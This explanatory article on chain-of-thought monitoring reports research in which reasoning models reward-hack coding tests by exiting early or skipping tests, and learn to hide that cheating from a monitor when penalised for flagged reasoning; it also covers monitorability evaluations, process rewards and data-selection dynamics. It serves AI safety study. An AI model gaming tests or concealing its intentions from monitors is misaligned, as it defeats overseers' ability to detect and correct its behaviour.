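Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI ran this experiment in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut the designers did not intend. Their model had to write code that passed a set of tests, and it found two general tricks. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. The model often described the trick in its reasoning before using it.

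The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model prompted to look for such cheating. It caught 95% of the runs that used these tricks when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions.

The researchers then changed the training reward to penalise reasoning that the monitor flagged. After a limited amount of this training, the model solved more tasks honestly than one trained without the penalty. With more training, it still cheated at a significant rate but learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning, so the monitor no longer caught it. The model trained without the penalty also cheated, but the monitor could still detect this from its reasoning.

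### An accidental penalty at Google

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally penalised reasoning. A penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote about them. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

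Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) on a small training run that penalised the model's reasoning and did not contribute to any production model. Mentions of hacking fell during the run, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the fall.

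If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Hacking terms fell much more, by 61%, so the model may often have kept mentioning its hacks but in fewer or vaguer words. A developer who tracked only these terms would have concluded that the model was improving.

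OpenAI has also accidentally graded some of its models' reasoning. It found no clear loss in how much the reasoning revealed, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have added. The two companies' findings are compatible, since a weak or infrequent penalty may do little damage. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure on reasoning would make it less informative, and aims not to grade it.

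### Reading the reasoning or only the actions and answers

These accidents matter because written reasoning is often the best evidence a monitor has. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses 13 evaluations to measure how good this evidence is. In that paper, "monitorability" means how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour. It is a matter of degree, unlike the formal notion in runtime verification, which concerns whether a definite verdict is still possible.

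The evaluations are of three types. In the first, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the hint changed the model's answer. In the second, the problems have only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In the third, researchers can reliably measure a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats, and the monitor has to predict it.

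Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and code for the main score, called g-mean². This score multiplies the monitor's accuracy on cases that have the property by its accuracy on cases that don't. A monitor that gets 90% of both kinds right scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero.

Monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors limited to actions and answers in almost every setting, and they improved more when given extra computing time. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor, so a developer can sometimes make monitoring easier by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slight loss of capability a "monitorability tax". There were exceptions, and in one test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, the reasoning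 revealed very little.

Asking the model about its behaviour afterwards, typically whether it had done anything "sketchy", also helped the monitor. The model's reasoning about the follow-up question gave the monitor more information than its answer did, so the models were less forthcoming with the user than in their own reasoning.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in models that pass each token through the same layers several times. When a small model did more passes, its final answers often became shorter and no longer explained how a cue in the prompt had influenced them, although the reasoning before those answers still did.

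This advantage may not last, even if developers never penalise reasoning. In December 2025, OpenAI found that two of its large reinforcement learning runs had not noticeably reduced monitorability. In March 2026, it reported that models were poor at controlling their reasoning when asked to, which suggested that they would also struggle to hide things in it. By November, OpenAI was less optimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control, and that better base models can solve more problems without writing any reasoning. These two abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but the paper concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way.

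Some evidence comes from released models. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not yet exist. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

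### Rewarding correct steps

Training on intermediate steps has a better record in mathematics. Two of the kinds of reward that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes are relevant here. An *outcome reward* is 1 if the final answer y to a problem x is correct and 0 otherwise. A *process reward* adds up a score for each of the T steps z₁, …, z_T:

R = Σ rₜ(x, z₁…zₜ), summed over t = 1, …, T

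Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 7. The outcome reward is zero, the same as for a solution that was wrong from the start. A process reward can give credit for the first six steps and show where the error is.

The best-known evidence for this approach is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., OpenAI, 2023). They collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and used them to train a model that scores solutions. When this model chose the best of 1,860 attempts at each problem, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a scorer trained only on final answers.

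But Lightman and colleagues used the scores to choose among finished solutions, and did not train the model that wrote the solutions to raise its scores. Their result shows that judging steps can identify good solutions, but not how prolonged training to satisfy such a judge affects a model's reasoning.

Step-level rewards remain in use, but they have known problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says they cost more to collect than outcome rewards and are easier to exploit if badly specified. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that they can make training unstable and solutions needlessly long. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the quality of step labels can distort conclusions about how well a model reasons.

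Outcome rewards can also teach a model some skill at judging reasoning steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained to judge whether final answers were right became better at finding errors in individual steps. This held across several model families, though one model got worse at judging steps later in training while still improving on final answers.

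Rewarding correct steps affects a model differently from penalising admissions of cheating. Correcting a wrong step in a proof improves the proof, and the model usually needs the correct step to reach the answer, but a model that stops writing "I'll skip the tests" can still skip them. The more a task depends on the written steps, the safer it is to reward them, although a model could still learn to write wrong steps that look correct to the judge.

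### Penalties on the answer alone

Scoring only the final output can also teach a model to hide things. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so a habit it learns for one can spread to the other. When researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its answer that it had cheated, it also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning, even though that information was useful for the task.

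A second effect arises because every token depends on the earlier ones. Harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking answer more likely, and if that answer earns a reward, training reinforces the reasoning along with it. Researchers have tested two changes to training that counter these effects. In two of three settings, the changes made reasoning more revealing without making the model worse at its task.

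*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that instead rewards reasoning for having high *mutual information* with the model's output, meaning that reading the reasoning makes the output easier to predict. If an output has probability 1/8 given the prompt alone and 1/2 given the prompt and the reasoning, the reasoning has supplied two bits of information about it. The method uses no monitor, so the model has none to evade during training.

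The researchers tried the method on three models whose reasoning other training had made less informative. One had learned to shorten its reasoning, another to get round a monitor, and a third had trained on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. Mutual information does not guarantee that people can understand the reasoning, because a private code could predict the output just as well. Developers would therefore still need to test the results with a separate monitor.

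### Blocking, and what happens to the blocked runs

A training penalty puts pressure on a model to conceal harmful reasoning, but blocking a run does not, because it leaves the model unchanged. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* draws this contrast between preventing a model from acting on harmful reasoning and training away the appearance of harmful intent. It notes that customers or regulators may give developers a reason to train away that appearance.

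If software blocks an agent's action and reports that the agent's reasoning triggered the block, the agent might try the same action again with different reasoning during that run. This adaptation won't carry over to later runs unless the software stores the exchange or a developer trains the model on it.

The pressure returns if the monitor's verdicts affect which runs the developer later trains on. Suppose the developer collects 1,000 runs, of which 900 are honest, 89 cheat openly and 11 cheat silently. It discards every run that the monitor flags or that fails the tests, then trains the next model on the rest. With the rates in the table above, about 257 honest runs, 4 open cheats and 10 silent ones remain. The share of runs that cheat has fallen from 10% to about 5.5%, but 70% of the remaining cheats are silent.

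If the company repeats the process and each new model reproduces the mix of runs it trained on, cheating rises again, to 12% after the second round, 31% after the third and 60% after the fourth. By then almost all of it is silent. Baker and colleagues observed the same pattern of early improvement followed by concealed cheating.

The company would have been better off not using the monitor to select training data. If it had selected runs only by whether they passed the tests, the model would cheat even more after four rounds, in about 93% of runs, but most of the cheating would be open. If the company then used the monitor to block runs in deployment, undetected cheating would make up 14% of all attempted runs, compared with 57% if it had also used the monitor to select training data. The same arithmetic applies to an activation probe, as long as the model can learn to cheat without raising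 the probe's score.

Neither policy fixes the tests, which pass every cheat but only 30% of honest attempts. Suppose the company added hidden tests that caught 80% of cheats, whether the run mentioned the cheating or hid it, and rejected no honest run that had passed the original tests. If the company selected training runs only by their test results, it would keep 20% of cheats and 30% of honest runs each round. Cheating would become rarer, and the selection would not favour runs that hid it over runs that mentioned it.
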